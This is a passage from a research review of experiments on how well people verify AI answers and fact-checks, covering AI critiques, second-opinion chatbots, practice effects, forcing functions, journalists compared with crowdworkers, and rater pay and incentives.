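GPT-4's suggestions were a mixture of both kinds. The researchers asked experts which suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer on the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The experts chose an average of 39%, or between two and three of the six suggestions per question. They chose 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled "high priority". Every set had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had to recognise it, research it and understand what they found. The experts did not assess the suggestions for the 36 questions GPT-4 got right.

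People who had the suggestions also moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than people who did not, but just as far towards its wrong ones. Perhaps questions they could not resolve made them less sure of right answers, as the useless paragraphs seem to have done in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing anything from GPT-4, and they also scored 73% on average. Recchia and colleagues report that two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited this group separately, and with ten people the true average could easily be 8 points higher or lower. But it is striking that these people did about as well as those who started from an answer with a 75% chance of being right.

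These results do not show that the suggestions failed because they came from the model under review. GPT-4 may have been poor at writing research questions for any model's answers. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same answers with suggestions from the same model, from a different but equally capable model, or from an expert. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues did not make this comparison either, since they tested only critics that were the same as, or closely related to, the model that wrote the answers.

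### Asking other AI systems or searching the web

Outside experiments, many people can check a chatbot's answer with a second chatbot or a search engine. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded which sources people chose. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers set the chatbot's first answers in advance so that everyone saw three right and three wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

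People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI summaries in search engines, were more accurate (p = .008). The number of ordinary web pages they opened did not predict accuracy (p = .66). Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with other AI tools as an alternative to web search.

But this is a correlation, because participants chose their own sources. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer (p < .001). Across the six questions, however, the same person was no more accurate when they used more AI sources than usual (p = .978). This pattern would arise if people who consult several AI systems are also more careful or better at judging answers.

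The comparison across one person's answers also does not prove that AI sources are useless, because people may consult more sources on questions they find hard, which would hide a benefit.

The link with accuracy was also clear only when the first chatbot was right (p = .019). When it was wrong, which is when independent help would have been most valuable, the link was weaker and could easily have been due to chance (p = .329). A second AI may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones, although the difference between the two results could also be due to chance.

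The researchers also didn't record what the other AI sources told people. Some participants may have consulted another OpenAI model, and others may have read a search engine's summary of the same pages the first chatbot had used. The study therefore can't show how much of the link, if any, came from independent information.

The questions were also unusually hard to answer by web search. The researchers wrote five of the six around points on which online sources conflict or mislead, and for the chatbot's wrong answers they chose the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but many sources name French Guiana, which is a French territory, not a country. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer online was therefore likely to find pages that made the same error, even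 though the chatbot had not written them.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open web pages or other AI sources, and more likely to send further messages to the chatbot whose answer they were supposed to check.

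## Practice, expertise and effort

Most participants in the experiments described so far were lay people who had an hour or less to get used to the task and the aid. People who check claims regularly may become better at it and may not benefit from an aid that helps beginners.

### Raters with more practice

In their final wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues reopened the study to their whole pool of raters, some of whom had also checked facts for other research teams. The raters judged sentences from the full set of 1,918, with no aid or with one of three versions of the AI's fact-check. An average of 471 people took part in each condition.

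Individuals with no aid were right on 82.7% of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The table compares individual accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 62%. The derived figures are estimated from other reported results.

| What people saw | Earlier comparison of aids | Final wave |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | About 76% (derived) |
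| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 67–71% (derived) | 70.0% |

The accuracy of people with no aid improved by about 7 points, to 74%, while people who saw the AI's full output stayed at around 70%. The full output had made no clear difference before, but now it lowered accuracy by 4 points (p = .004). The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could reduce people's accuracy more now that they judged better on their own.

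In the final wave, quotations no longer gave a clear benefit (p = .647, on a slightly larger set of sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 70%). Their estimated effect, in log-odds, was 0.31 in the earlier comparison and 0.08 in this wave. But the true effect in this wave could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.44, which includes the earlier estimate, so the result does not show that the benefit had disappeared.

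### Why unassisted accuracy rose

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but it could also have come from weaker raters dropping out. For example, if 40% of the original raters were right 64% of the time and the other 60% were right 82.5% of the time, the average would be 75.1%. If all the weaker raters then left, the average would rise to 82.5% without anyone learning anything. Jain and colleagues do not report how the same people's accuracy changed between waves, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

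People may also have worked more slowly. Participants judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the final one. Aids could explain part of this drop, since they slow people down and the second figure covers all four conditions. But to explain all of it, the aids would have had to more than double the time people took per sentence.

An organiser's choice of aid depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the same people learned, their aid should change as they improve, but if the weaker checkers left, quotations may still help each new recruit.

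### A month of checking with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks. Of the 105 who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer, and then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

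Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points, but people did not get better at judging items on their own. They were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. They were 15.3 points less accurate on the new items they judged right after using the chatbot than in the first session (p < .001), almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

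Rani and colleagues warn that AI may erode people's ability to detect false news. The evidence for lasting harm is weak, because the only clear decline came right after people used the chatbot. No group did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness late in the sessions could also explain the decline.

Before the study, the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong. The study therefore does not show how people cope with wrong advice, but participants did get reliable feedback on every item they discussed. They still did not learn to spot fakes, perhaps because they discussed only 12 items and the chatbot did the research for them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters with no aid judged more sentences and had to do their own research.

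### Journalists and lay people

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared 27 journalists with 406 crowdworkers in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. Each person judged eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI. Two of the eight ratings were wrong. Some participants saw only the rating. Others also saw either highlighted text and a readability score or a short explanation written by people, who could draw on fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

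| | Alone | With the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI's accuracy was 75%, slightly higher than the crowdworkers' and much lower than the journalists'. A more accurate AI might have helped the journalists too. With only 27 journalists and eight items, the study could also have missed a gain of a few points.

Among people who saw written explanations, crowdworkers were not significantly less accurate than journalists. But only ten journalists saw these explanations, so there could still be a sizeable gap in accuracy. Schmitt and colleagues also found that written explanations led to blind trust in the AI, especially among crowdworkers.

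Journalists followed the two wrong ratings less often than crowdworkers did. The researchers had attached these ratings to clearly true or clearly false items to make the errors easier to notice, so the result may not hold for subtle errors. Media literacy, as measured by a questionnaire, does not seem to explain the journalists' advantage. Without the AI, crowdworkers who rated their own skills highly were about as accurate as those who rated them poorly, and less accurate than journalists who scored themselves similarly.

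### What professional fact-checkers ask for

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from several continents about their work and the tools they use. The participants' work is broader than the experimental task. They choose which claims to check, look for original sources such as court documents or official statistics, and contact experts when no document settles the question. Many of the claims they check are partly true. They publish their findings in an article with enough detail for readers to repeat the check.

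This affects which aids they find useful. Automated systems often retrieve Wikipedia pages or news reports, but these fact-checkers want the original source. They also want to know what the system searched for, which sources it checked and which sentence or video frame led to its verdict. Warren and colleagues add that a system should identify missing information so the fact-checker can ask an expert for it.

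A confidence figure alone was of little use to them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said it would make them more sceptical unless it came with a reason, such as the data coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. They needed less explanation from tools that only suggest claims to check, since a poor suggestion does little harm.

The interviews show what professionals want, but not whether getting it would make them more accurate. People do not always prefer the aids that best protect them from an AI's errors.

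### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. Depending on the version, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time, and suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Each person worked under two conditions. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is derived from the other two.

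| | Where the AI was wrong | Where the AI was right (derived) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| With a forcing function | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing functions more than tripled accuracy where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with forcing functions also seem to have rejected more of the AI's right answers. At these rates, forcing improves overall accuracy if

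0.19(1 − q) > 0.05q

that is, if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The three versions did not clearly differ, so the experiment does not show that giving a first answer works better than waiting.

Forcing functions have drawbacks. People found these designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A 30-second wait per claim would also add ten minutes to a batch of 20. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took about 20 minutes to check that many claims with ChatGPT's explanations.

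Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This was true when people had to identify both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When they only had to find the right ingredient, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong by similar amounts for those who enjoy such thinking (from 8% to 29%) and those who do not (from 9% to 26%).

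Later tests on other tasks have had mixed results. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people check facts better with an AI if they answer before seeing its view. Rani and colleagues, Schmitt and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues all asked participants for a first answer, but none had a comparison group that saw the AI's view immediately. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's view of a headline, but this did not help.

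Another approach is to prepare people before they start. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) identifies 39 cognitive biases that could affect fact-checking and proposes 11 countermeasures, including training people and telling them about the AI system in advance. General warnings may not be enough, since the ones Jain and colleagues gave did not prevent over-reliance.

### Pay, time limits and feedback

People who check an AI's answers can still rely on them too much. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used a checking tool at least once, but some accepted wrong answers without checking them. How much effort people put into checking may depend partly on the conditions they work under, which vary between studies.

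| Experiment | Pay | Time | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $3 for the best performer in each batch | No deadline described | None described |
| Warren | £4.50 for eight claims | Up to five minutes per claim | None described |
| Rani and colleagues | $8 per 40-minute session, plus $3 for completing all three | Up to nine exchanges per item | The chatbot argued for the right answer |
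| Jain and colleagues | By the hour | No limit per sentence described | Only in an introductory quiz |

A flat fee gives people an incentive to work quickly. Excluding time for instructions and questionnaires, someone in Warren's experiment who spent five minutes on each claim would earn £6.75 an hour, while someone who spent one minute would earn £33.75. Hourly pay removes this incentive, and Jain and colleagues also told people to put quality before quantity.

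Paying people a bonus for accuracy had a limited effect in the study by Jain and colleagues. With the bonus, people with no aid did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it, p = .049), but not clearly better overall. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Extra effort may help less when people already have a plausible answer.

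Jain and colleagues also used raters who were closer to professionals. The people who supplied the correct labels had special training in fact-checking. Another group, who wrote the fact-checks the AI learned from, had a detailed tutorial, and software rejected their work if, for example, a quotation did not match the search results word for word. Participants in the experiments had only a short tutorial and a quiz, and no such check on their work. Their results may therefore poorly predict how trained raters would use the same aids. None of these experiments tested the effect of quotas or tight deadlines, which may matter in commercial rating work.

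Professional fact-checkers get feedback from colleagues and editors. Warren and colleagues interviewed one fact-checker who had repeated a check about seven times as a story was redrafted, and another whose organisation publishes only when the whole team agrees. Colleagues can catch an error that one person has accepted from an AI, but they may be less likely to if they have all read the same AI explanation.
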